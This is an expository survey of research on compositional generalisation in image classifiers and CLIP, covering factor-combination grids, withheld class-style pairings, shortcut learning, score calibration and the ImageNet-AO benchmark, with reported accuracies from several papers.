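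Colour is also misleading in this grid. Half the green training objects are circles and half are triangles, so a classifier that predicted shape from colour alone would be right half the time in training. On the test cells it would always be wrong, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a grid of ten shapes and ten colours with one empty cell in each row and column, the same classifier would be right only a ninth of the time in training, barely better than chance. Filling in more of a grid therefore shows each shape in more colours and makes colour less useful for predicting shape.

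### Vehicles from unfamiliar angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, used this design for networks that had to name both an object and the viewing angle. From iLab-2M, a dataset of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, they used six categories, such as bus and tank, and six viewing directions, which makes 36 combinations. Another dataset, Biased-Cars, has 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of angle. Two more show handwritten digits, one at nine positions and the other at nine sizes.

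For testing, the researchers withheld one cell from each row and column. They built several training sets from the remaining cells, each covering more of the grid than the last but containing the same number of images. Each iLab-2M training set had 70,000 images, so a set covering half the grid had about 3,900 per cell, and a set covering all 30 available cells had about 2,300.

Accuracy on the withheld pairings rose substantially as the training sets included more combinations of category and angle. Accuracy on new images of the training pairings fell somewhat, because each category appeared at more angles and each angle with more categories. A developer who tested only on familiar pairings would therefore have preferred the less varied training set, even though it led to lower accuracy on new pairings.

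A larger set of cells is also more likely to include angles close to the withheld ones, which might have explained the improvement. Madan and colleagues ruled this out by starting with the closest angles and then adding progressively more distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld pairings still rose, even though the added images looked less like the test images.

They also compared a shared network, which uses the same layers for category and angle and splits only at the end, with separate networks trained for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar pairings, but the separate networks did much better on withheld pairings, where networks that split partway through fell in between. The number of units (the network's elementary detectors) does not explain the separate networks' advantage, since small separate networks beat a shared network with eight times as many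 units.

Most image classifiers predict only the object, so they already resemble the category classifier in a separate pair. The comparison matters mainly for systems that predict several properties at once. The result about variety is more useful for a cow classifier.

### Units that respond to one factor

Madan and colleagues suspected that separate networks do better because their units specialise. A unit that responds to a Ford Thunderbird from any angle should also respond to it from a new angle. A unit that responds only to the front of a Thunderbird is no help when the car appears from the side. They measured this with three scores, using each unit's average activity in every cell, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

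selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

For a unit that prefers one category, a is its average activity for that category and b is its average for the others. The highest and lowest activities are those for the preferred category across all angles. Suppose a unit's activity for Thunderbirds averages 0.8 and ranges from 0.7 to 1, while its activity for other cars averages 0.2. Its selectivity is then 0.6, its invariance 0.7 and its specialisation about 0.65. A unit that responds only to the front of a Thunderbird has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialisation is 0. The scores for units that prefer an angle work the same way, with category and angle swapped.

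Specialisation in the last convolutional layer rose as the training set covered more pairings of category and angle, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. In shared networks, about half the units became selective for a category and half for an angle, but less strongly than units in separate networks. These results fit the proposed explanation but do not prove it, since training on more pairings could raise both specialisation and accuracy without one causing the other.

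Built-in invariance clearly mattered in one case. The standard network ends with a pooling step that averages its features over all positions in the image. When the researchers removed this step, the network's ability to recognise digits in withheld positions dropped to the baseline. Pooling works here because position is easy to average over, but no comparably simple operation averages over every background a cow might appear against.

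Other networks share this weakness. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, and none did well on all the tests of new combinations and new values. Performance dropped most on MPI3D-Real, a set of photographs of objects on a robotic finger. Models did better on Shapes3D, which shows an object in a simple computer-generated room, perhaps because the floor, wall and object always occupy the same parts of the picture. When one factor, such as size, went beyond its training range, the models usually predicted a value within that range but still got the other factors right.

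### More images or more combinations

Madan and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and varied the number of pairings. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied both. They describe a grid by n, the number of values of each factor, and k, the number of training combinations for each value. The grid of shapes and colours above has n = 3 and k = 2.

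With a grid of that size, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch was almost perfect on combinations it had seen in training. On withheld combinations, its accuracy at naming coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78 percentage points. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3 to 17 points, so a single score for "new combinations" can hide large differences between factors.

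The researchers increased the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000 on two datasets and to as many as 120,000 on two others, but accuracy on withheld combinations remained 60 to 80 points lower than on familiar ones. Using k = 1 limits what this experiment can show. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can identify the shape from its colour without making any training errors, and adding more red squares won't correct this. But the researchers also tested more images with k = 2, where colour no longer determines shape, on the MPI3D photographs and again found no benefit.

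Training on more varied combinations helped. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on withheld combinations of ten digits and ten colours.

| Combinations in training | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

The ResNet-50's error rate on withheld combinations fell from 34% in the first row to 5% in the second, even though the second row had half as many images of each combination. On a set of abstract shapes, by contrast, increasing the vision transformer's training images from 60,000 to 120,000 without adding combinations lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 57.3%. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test combinations, so all these accuracies are somewhat inflated.

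Making colour a worse guide to the digit probably explains part of the benefit, but not all of it, because accuracy also rose when the researchers increased n and left k unchanged. With k = 2, each colour narrows the choice to two shapes whether there are three shapes or ten, so colour is a better guide to the shape in the larger grid. Having to tell more shapes and colours apart seems to help in itself.

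The researchers then examined the networks' internal features. When training included less than about a tenth of the combinations, the features did not reliably distinguish the values of each factor. With a quarter to three quarters, a new classifier trained on every combination could identify both factors from the features almost perfectly, but the network's own classifier got only 60% to 80% of the withheld combinations right. The features in this range therefore contained the necessary information, but the network's own classifier did not use it correctly. Above three quarters, the features became close to additive, meaning that the vector for a green square was roughly a "green" part plus a "square" part, and accuracy on most datasets passed 90%. Uselis and colleagues prove that with perfectly additive features and some further conditions, two training combinations per value are enough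 to recover all the rest.

### Models that arrive already trained

If web-scale training produced additive features, a model such as CLIP would need very few combinations to learn a new grid. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier on the features of each pretrained network, leaving the network itself unchanged. Two of the networks, DINO and its successor DINOv2, learn from images without labels or captions. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on withheld combinations of the abstract shapes, by the share of combinations it trained on.

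| Pretrained model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Across the datasets, all the pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still needed varied combinations. CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. On the MPI3D photographs, a method based on the assumption that features are additive identified colours almost perfectly but did worse on shapes.

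In these tests, the grid controls only the small classifier's training data, not CLIP's. CLIP's errors are more informative than its successes, because its training data may have included the withheld combinations. That data probably had gaps too. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in the LAION-400M collection and found that most possible pairs never appeared, even for common words. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" were rare or missing.

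### Testing every pair of factors at once

The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors make 15 pairs, and the usual procedure trains a new model for each pair. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that needs only one training run per model, however many factors there are.

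The protocol reserves some values of each factor, for example "small" for size, "blue" for colour and "cube" for shape. In the easier version, only small blue cubes are missing from training, so the model still trains on small red cubes and large blue cubes. In the harder version, every object with two or more reserved values is missing, so the model trains on small objects, blue objects and cubes, but never on an object that combines two of these. If each factor has two values, the easier version withholds one of the eight combinations and the harder version four. In their experiments, the researchers adjusted the reserved values so that the training sets stayed the same size.

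The new protocol withholds about 40% of the images, compared with 10% in the pair-by-pair tests, and accuracy was 11.6 points lower on average, so it would exaggerate the effect of a single missing pair. The main differences between types of model were the same under both protocols, so the new one still seems adequate for comparing models.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets. Almost all had perfect accuracy when no combination was missing, and accuracy usually fell as the test objects shared fewer properties with the nearest training objects. On Shapes3D and dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, most models were nearly perfect in the easier version and did poorly in the harder one. A model can pass the easier version by treating "small cube" as a single thing, since the training data included small cubes in other colours.

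The next table shows how much the results of the pair-by-pair tests depend on the dataset. An answer counts as correct only if the model gets both factors right. The last column is for models with a separate network for each factor.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, familiar combinations | ResNet-18, withheld combinations | Separate networks, withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100% | 90.0% | 96.9% |
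| Cars3D | 95.9% | 52.3% | 73.4% |
| MPI3D | 100% | 45.5% | 64.7% |
| I-RAVEN | 100% | 37.7% | 100% |
| dSprites | 100% | 0% | 84.3% |

The zero on dSprites comes from a single pair of factors, shape and size, which was also difficult in the other datasets that included it. Many larger networks scored zero on it too. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not solve the general problem. Separate networks did better on every dataset, in line with Madan and colleagues' results.

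In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ImageNet mostly reduced accuracy on withheld combinations, which seems to conflict with the results of Uselis and colleagues. On Cars3D, a ResNet-101 scored 59.7% on withheld combinations when trained from scratch and 26.3% when pretrained. One difference is that Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained networks instead of leaving the features unchanged. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can damage useful features, as it did when CLIP learned to rely on background colours. Their training settings may also have been unsuitable for some pretrained networks, since a pretrained DenseNet-121 classified only 49% of its Cars3D training images correctly.

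### Attribute Invariant Networks

Using separate networks means adding another complete network for every new factor. Camposampiero and colleagues designed Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) to keep most of the benefit with less duplication. An AIN has a small first layer for each factor, a large middle part that all factors share, and a small output layer for each factor. To name the colour, the AIN passes the image through the colour input layer, the shared part and the colour output layer. It names the shape in a second pass, which uses the shape layers and the same shared part.

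When the network gets a shape wrong during training, the correction changes the shape layers and the shared part but leaves the colour layers alone. In an ordinary network, the same correction also changes features used to identify colour. The researchers prove this property of the training updates, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished network will ignore colour when it names a shape.

The table shows accuracy on withheld combinations for four of the six datasets. All three designs are based on a ResNet-18. A prediction counts as correct only if the model gets every factor right.

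| Design | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% | none |
| AIN | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% | 6.4–16% |
| Separate networks | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% | 300–600% |

AINs gained an average of 23.43 percentage points over the ordinary network across the six datasets, with at most 16% more parameters. The gain on I-RAVEN was 55 points, but if the datasets count equally, the average gain on the other five is about 17 points.

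An AIN also needs more computation than its parameter count suggests. The shared part processes each image once per factor, so a model with six factors does roughly six times the computation of an ordinary network. AINs use less memory than separate networks, but probably don't save much time. Both designs need a label for every factor, and few photograph collections record the background, lighting and viewpoint of each picture.

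### Encoding a scene as separate objects

The grids so far mostly have one main object per image. With several objects, a model also has to represent which properties belong together. For example, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the same colours and shapes as one with a blue cube and a red sphere. Object-centric representations are meant to help by describing each object with its own vector. Ordinary "dense" features have one vector for each patch of the image, so an object's properties may be spread over many vectors.

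In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared dense features with object-centric representations on computer-generated scenes with several objects. The dense features came from two pretrained models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. To get the object-centric representations, they trained an extra stage called slot attention, which compresses the dense features (256 vectors for DINOv2) into seven vectors, called slots, and must reconstruct the originals from them. A transformer with two or five layers then received either the dense features or the slots, along with a question about the scene, such as what an object is made of, and learned to choose the answer.

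The researchers withheld a fifth of all possible objects for testing, where each object is a combination of factors such as shape, size and material. Each training set had 40,000 images, but the sets covered different shares of the remaining objects. On the datasets CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, the most varied set covered 80% of possible objects and the least varied 20%. On Super-CLEVR, which has many more factors, the shares were 10% and 1%. The table gives the accuracy of answers obtained using DINOv2 for scenes made of withheld objects.

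| Dataset and variety in training | Two layers, dense | Two layers, object-centric | Five layers, dense | Five layers, object-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, most varied | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| CLEVRTex, least varied | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Super-CLEVR, most varied | 60.9% | 60.6% | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Super-CLEVR, least varied | 49.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| MOVi-C, most varied | 57.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
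| MOVi-C, least varied | 51.4% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

With the smaller answering network, object-centric features did better in almost every case. With the larger one, dense features did better when the training data was varied, and the two were nearly tied when it wasn't. Results with SigLIP2 were similar. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric features are better for harder generalisation, but with the five-layer network the advantage of these features on the least varied training sets is at most 0.4 points.

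The clearer advantage of object-centric features is efficiency. On the most varied Super-CLEVR set, dense features needed 1.5 times the computation to match the best object-centric result, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. On MOVi-C, dense features overtook object-centric ones only with the larger answering network and the full 40,000 images. But these comparisons count only the answering network's computation and leave out the training of the slots, which the researchers repeated for every dataset and level of variety.

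The variety of the training images mattered more than the choice of features. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied set as with all 40,000 from the set of intermediate variety, which covered half as many objects. On MOVi-C, unfamiliar backgrounds made little further difference, so the unfamiliar objects seem to have been the main difficulty.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network the true properties of every object in place of image features. The network answered questions about familiar objects almost perfectly, but after training on the least varied CLEVRTex set, its accuracy on withheld ones stayed below 80%. So some errors on new combinations arise after the objects have been described correctly, and better vision alone would not prevent them.

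### How well the grids predict results on photographs

These grids are far simpler than photographs of cows on beaches. They have a handful of factors, which the researchers label and vary independently, whereas many factors change together in a photograph. Camposampiero et al. and Kapl et al. both leave tests on less controlled images to future work.

The same ResNet-18 scored 90% on withheld combinations in one synthetic dataset and zero in another, so there's no reason to expect either figure on photographs. It's also unclear whether synthetic grids understate or overstate the problem. Schott and colleagues found larger drops on more realistic images, which suggests that simple grids understate it. But most networks in these experiments trained only on the grid, while a model trained on billions of web images has seen many more combinations, so the grids may also overstate it.

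The benefit of variety has better support, because it appeared in photographs of toy vehicles and of objects on a robotic finger as well as in computer-generated scenes. The photographs were still taken in laboratories, with controlled viewpoints and few kinds of object. Ahmed and colleagues' test, which also withheld pairings, used COCO objects pasted onto real scenes and so comes closer to everyday pictures.

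Two short papers from 2022 propose a compromise between control and realism. *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition* and its companion, *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation through the Appropriate Lens?*, start from large collections of natural images and withhold some combinations of class and attribute. For example, a researcher could include rotated pictures of every animal except dogs in the training set, then test on rotated dogs. The first paper reports that rotations, image corruptions and abstract depictions may be harder to handle than earlier results suggested. A model trained on rotated cats may recognise other rotated cats without having learned to handle rotation in general. The same design works for style, by withholding drawings of some classes while training on drawings of others.

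If a developer can afford 1,000 more photographs of cows, the grid results support taking them in many kinds of places rather than only in meadows. The developer would still have to withhold some places from training and test on them to measure how much this helps.

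## CLIP tested on known classes in an unfamiliar style

In a combination grid, one factor can be the style of the picture, with photographs, paintings and sketches as columns and object classes as rows. Suppose a classifier has to recognise a sketch of a lion. Its training set may have had no sketches at all, which leaves a whole column empty, or sketches of everything except lions, which leaves one cell empty. In experiments with CLIP and other networks, including sketches of other classes in the training set often didn't help, even though they show how pencil lines represent objects.

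### CLIP trained without drawings

CLIP did much better than earlier networks on drawings and paintings, but its training pictures came from the web, which is full of both. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured how much CLIP's success depends on training on such pictures. They took LAION-200M, a version of the LAION-400M collection without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 of its pictures by hand as natural if they had fine texture, as photographs do, or as renditions if their texture was flat or simplified. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the selected pictures were in the right group. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M, about 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

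The researchers trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on 57 million natural pictures and trained the same network on two other sets of that size. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
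| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Networks trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as networks trained with them, but about as accurate on natural pictures. The relative drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more photographs alone seem unlikely to close the gap. More photographs still helped a little, because they reduced the number of renditions a network needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

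The result also qualifies the 2023 study in which some of the same researchers found that CLIP stayed accurate when trained without the web pictures most similar to the test pictures. At least 6.4% of the remaining training pictures were renditions, so CLIP could still learn what drawings look like.

However, the 13 million renditions probably included many drawings of the tested classes, so the experiment can't show whether CLIP needs drawings in general or drawings of each class it has to recognise.

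### Four training sets and the same test pictures

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated these two needs. They used DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and simple doodles called Quickdraw. They chose 15 classes for testing, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light, mostly at random but from different categories. For each test style, they built four training sets:

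- photographs of all 345 classes, with almost nothing in other styles
- photographs and four other styles, all with every class, but nothing in the test style
- photographs of every class, plus the other 330 classes in the test style
- photographs and four other styles with every class, plus the other 330 classes in the test style.

For each test style, the researchers tested every model on the same pictures of the 15 chosen classes in that style. The model had to choose among all 345 class names. Most of the training photographs came from ImageNet-Captions, a set of about half a million pictures with text from the web. DomainNet has no captions, so the researchers used templates to generate captions such as "a sketch of a lion". The training sets for each test style were the same size, except that the photograph-only set was slightly smaller. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image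 network three times on each set.

The table gives average accuracy on the 15 classes. For the last row, the researchers added training pictures of those classes in the test style, so it shows the model's accuracy when the training data includes every combination of class and style.

| Training set | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
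| Photographs, 330 classes in test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Many styles, test style left out | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Many styles, 330 classes in test style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Many styles, all classes in test style | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, with no DomainNet sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. This is more than two-fifths of the way to the 44.3% in the last row. With sketches of 330 other classes added, accuracy was 2 points lower. Filling the 15 empty cells as well raised it by 16 points. On clip art, adding images of other classes barely changed accuracy, and filling the empty cells raised it by 9 points.

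A few examples per class were not enough to close the gap. When the researchers gradually filled the empty cells, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures added, except on Quickdraw, and reached its maximum only when they had added them all.

### Whether partial exposure does harm

The 2-point drop on sketches could be chance, since results varied by about a point between runs. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment on clip art and sketches with two other image networks, two larger collections of captioned pictures, a different training objective, and BLIP, a related training method. This gave 12 more comparisons between a varied training set that left out the test style and one that included 330 classes in that style. Partial exposure did better in seven and worse in five, and the average difference was practically zero. The evidence shows no reliable benefit from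 partial exposure for CLIP and similar models, but it doesn't establish harm.

The evidence of harm is stronger when the training set contains only photographs and the test style. Accuracy was lower than with photographs alone in 9 of the 12 such comparisons. The largest drop, from 48.3% to 41.7% on sketches, occurred with CC12M, one of the larger collections.

Accuracy fell more clearly for ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels instead of captions. When the training data covered many styles, adding images of 330 classes in the test style lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.8% to 25.0% on clip art and from 27.4% to 22.2% on sketches.

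### Style as a clue to the class

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning a shortcut. Every DomainNet sketch in the partly filled training sets shows one of 330 classes, and none shows a lion. A model can therefore learn that sketches are never lions, a rule that fits all the training data but makes the model misclassify any sketched lion in the test.

Two earlier studies produced extreme versions of this shortcut. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) trained a network on paintings of the seven classes in PACS and got 61.7% accuracy on sketches. They then replaced the giraffe paintings with giraffe sketches. A network trained on this new set labelled every sketch "giraffe", and accuracy fell to 13%, the share of giraffes in the test set. The replacement had made the training set more similar to the test set,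 reducing the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ, from 147.5 to 96.0. Making training pictures look more like test pictures can therefore make a classifier worse.

In *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training*, Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023) trained a network on green digits from 0 to 4 and red digits from 5 to 9. It classified none of the green digits from 5 to 9 correctly, while a network trained only on red digits from 5 to 9 got 97.2% of them right. The mistakes suggest that the first network used colour to rule out half the digits and then shape to choose among the rest.

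The comparison is a little unfair, because a network trained only on 5 to 9 isn't trained to answer with a lower digit. Banatt and colleagues addressed this on PACS by adding the extra classes in a third style instead of the test style. For paintings, accuracy then mostly stayed close to its original level. Adding them in the test style reduced accuracy in all 12 pairings of styles, and accuracy fell from 65.4% to 0.4% in the photograph-to-sketch pairing. GroupDRO reduced the average drop in accuracy from about 32 points to 12, but it requires a style label for each training picture.

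These drops are far larger than those in the CLIP experiments, probably because style revealed much more about the class. A sketch ruled out six of the seven classes in the giraffe experiment but only 15 of 345 in DomainNet, where a model therefore had little to gain from learning which classes a style excluded.

To test for the shortcut in CLIP, Kempf and colleagues replaced the DomainNet sketches in training with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes don't overlap with DomainNet's 345. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but none of the classes sketched in training were possible answers. Accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9% when training included many styles, and from 19.2% to 27.1% when photographs were the only other style. The ordinary classifier gained 7.9 points, reaching 30.1%.

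These results support the shortcut explanation. They also show that sketches of unrelated things can help, since CLIP reached 36.9% with them and 30.1% without any sketches. The model may still associate sketches with the classes it had seen as sketches, but those classes may have been missing from the list of answers. If so, the errors could return if a user added their names. The replacement sketches also came from a different collection, so their look or quality may account for part of the gain.

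### Correcting the scores

If a shortcut only makes some classes too likely, a model may still have the information it needs to recognise the others. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024), Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on renditions or sketches of half the classes, and tested them on all the classes in the same style. Fine-tuning reduced average accuracy on the classes left out of it from 23.8% to 3.5%. But when the researchers allowed only those classes as answers, accuracy improved during fine-tuning. The networks could still tell the left-out classes apart and scored them too low compared with the other half.

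The correction adds a constant γ to the score of every absent class:

corrected score = original score + γ, if the class was absent from fine-tuning

Mai and colleagues tried two ways of setting γ without pictures of the absent classes in the new style. The first used the average gap between the scores of the two groups, and raised accuracy on the absent classes to 30.5% with almost no loss on the fine-tuning classes. The second treated some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and looked for the γ that balanced the two groups. It reached 54.0% on the absent classes, but accuracy on the fine-tuning classes fell from 81.3% to 60.1%. Fine-tuning on all the classes gave 69.8% on the classes that had been absent, so the correction recovered much of the loss, but less than new pictures of those classes would.

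This is indirect evidence about CLIP's shortcut, because the fine-tuning data had no pictures of the absent classes in any style. Scores on those classes might have fallen even if style had no effect. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, every class still appeared in photographs throughout training.

### The failure on Quickdraw

The shortcut doesn't seem to explain the whole failure on Quickdraw. After training on many styles and on doodles of 330 classes, CLIP recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 withheld classes, so almost none of its ability to recognise doodles carried over to them.

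Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. About half of them named the style, so CLIP might have matched doodles with words such as "doodle" instead of with the same objects in other styles. When the researchers used only neutral words such as "picture", CLIP's final vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other styles, but accuracy on the withheld classes was even lower, at 0.7%.

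They then looked at the earlier layers. For each class and style, they estimated how much setting each neuron's activity to zero would change the score for the correct class. They kept the most important tenth of the neurons in every layer and traced the three strongest inputs to each one, which produced a network of neurons called a circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles was 0.218 for Quickdraw and averaged 0.268 for the other styles. Quickdraw also shared fewer important neurons with other styles, and its intermediate features were less similar to theirs.

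The researchers concluded that CLIP had processed doodles too separately. If it recognises a doodle of a cat through a circuit that photographs of cats don't use, training on photographs of lions can't help it recognise a doodle of a lion. In line with this, models trained on many styles shared more features between styles in their final vectors than models trained on photographs did. The difference was about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches.

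The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational because the researchers didn't make the circuits more alike and check whether accuracy rose. Infographics had the next-lowest circuit similarity and accuracy, which fits the explanation, but they were also hard for CLIP when no combination was missing.

### The class-by-style benchmark of 2024

Missing combinations look like a much more serious problem in an earlier benchmark. *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) arranged DomainNet as a grid of 2,070 cells, one for each pairing of 345 classes with six styles, and withheld about a fifth of the cells. After fine-tuning on the rest, a CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 82.0% on new pictures from the training cells and 7.5% on pictures from the withheld cells.

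Most of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the cells. They withheld the ones on which CLIP had done worst before fine-tuning, when its accuracy was 61.7% on the future training cells and 6.6% on the others. So 55 points of the 75-point gap already existed. The gain from fine-tuning is more informative. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the training cells and by less than one point on the withheld cells. Even this difference may exaggerate the problem, because the withheld pictures were unusually hard.

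On Office-Home, a smaller collection with 65 classes in four styles, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training cells from 89.2% to 94.3% and on the withheld cells from 50.3% to 51.0%. Training only a new final layer reduced accuracy on the withheld cells to 41.0%, although CLIP's features were unchanged. As in the experiments with corrected scores, the low accuracy was at least partly due to the final classification step.

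Wang and colleagues trained one final layer to predict the class and another to predict the style, while pushing the two layers to use perpendicular directions in feature space. They then froze both layers and fine-tuned the rest of the network. This raised accuracy on Office-Home's withheld cells from 51.0% to 54.3%, and to 56.9% after they averaged the network's weights with those of the original CLIP. On DomainNet, the method without the averaging did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) develops a related method that also trains CLIP to recognise styles and penalises overlap between the features it uses for style and for class.

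### One factor, two kinds of shift

In experiments by Kempf and colleagues, the same sketches of lions were an appearance shift for models trained without sketches and a compositional shift for models trained on sketches of other classes. The type of shift therefore depends on the training data, not just on the test pictures or their style.

Diversity shift and correlation shift reflect this difference. Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and the test set has equal numbers of cow and camel drawings. If style is the only feature we count, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. If we then replace 250 of the camel photographs with camel drawings, the two sets overlap in style. A quarter of the training pictures are now drawings, so diversity shift falls to ½ × 0.75 = 0.375. But every drawing in training shows a camel, so a network can learn to associate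 drawings with camels. Only half of the test drawings show camels, so correlation shift rises to ½ × √(0.25 × 1) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25.

Sivaprasad and colleagues drew a similar distinction using the 2012 statistical definitions. They classified a completely new style as covariate shift, and styles missing from only some classes as general dataset shift, which fits none of the narrower types. But if the input is the whole picture, both could count as covariate shift, like the cows and camels on reversed backgrounds.

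The distinction affects which pictures a developer should collect. When a style is missing for every class, pictures in other styles can help. The CLIP results suggest that clip art and paintings are a reasonable substitute for sketches. When a style is missing only for certain classes, more pictures of the other classes in that style may not help. Someone who wants to recognise sketches of 15 products should collect sketches of those products. If that's impossible, sketches of things that will never be possible answers are a better choice than sketches of competing products.

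Neither kind of shift is always worse. CLIP did about as well when its training data included 330 of the 345 classes in the test style as when it included none, whereas a PACS classifier failed badly when giraffes were the only class shown as sketches in training. The strength of the link between style and class in training seems to matter more than whether the style is wholly or partly missing.

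Mayilvahanan et al. and Kempf et al. trained their CLIP models from scratch on at most tens of millions of pictures, so those models' accuracy is weak evidence of how well current ones recognize an ordinary sketch of a lion. Training sets of billions of web pictures probably include many such sketches. The combinations they lack are more likely to be ones that people rarely draw or photograph.

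## CLIP tested on objects with unusual attributes

CLIP's training pictures probably include many cows on beaches, so a test of new combinations needs stranger pictures, such as a beaver made of chocolate, and some evidence that the training pictures included no chocolate beavers. Kempf and colleagues built the training sets for their CLIP models themselves, so they knew which sketches were not in them, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what was left out of the original CLIP's training set.

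Researchers can search public collections such as LAION-400M, but mostly by caption, and captions rarely list everything in a picture. If a shop advertised a chocolate beaver as "Canada Day gifts", a search for "chocolate" and "beaver" would miss it. A search with no results makes it likely that a combination is new but doesn't prove it. An early benchmark, *CREPE* (2023), has separate tests for models trained on each of three public collections, and divides each test into combinations that the collection contains and those it lacks.

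### ImageNet-AO

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, generated pictures of things that hardly anyone would photograph. They paired 140 adjectives for colours, materials, shapes and textures with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. SDXL Turbo, a program that turns text into images, then made about three pictures for each of the 140,000 pairs. The researchers applied three filters:

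- People checked whether each picture showed the object and whether the object had the attribute, and removed it if either answer was no.
- A caption search covered public collections used to train CLIP models, including LAION and CommonPool. The researchers dropped a pair if both words occurred in the same caption, even far apart.
- An image search found the training pictures most similar to each generated one, and the researchers dropped pairs with close matches.

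About 60,000 pictures of roughly 23,000 pairs remained, including straw bathtubs, checkered platypuses and purple crayfish. This dataset is called ImageNet-AO, for "attribute-object".

The caption search is strict, since a caption like "chocolate cake with a toy beaver" would be enough to rule out the chocolate beaver. The image search can catch pictures with uninformative captions. But neither search covered OpenAI's collection or WebLI, a private Google collection. The pairs are probably new to models trained on those two as well, since they are missing from similar public collections, but nobody outside the companies can check.

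### Accuracy by training collection

Abbasi and colleagues tested about 90 CLIP-type models. Each had to pick the right pair from all 23,000 or so. The table compares models that share one design, ViT-L/14, but were trained on different datasets.

| Training collection | Accuracy on ImageNet-AO |
|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 63.5% |
| CommonPool, filtered by match between picture and caption | 62.6% |
| DataComp | 61.8% |
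| LAION-400M | 59.7% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 54.7% |
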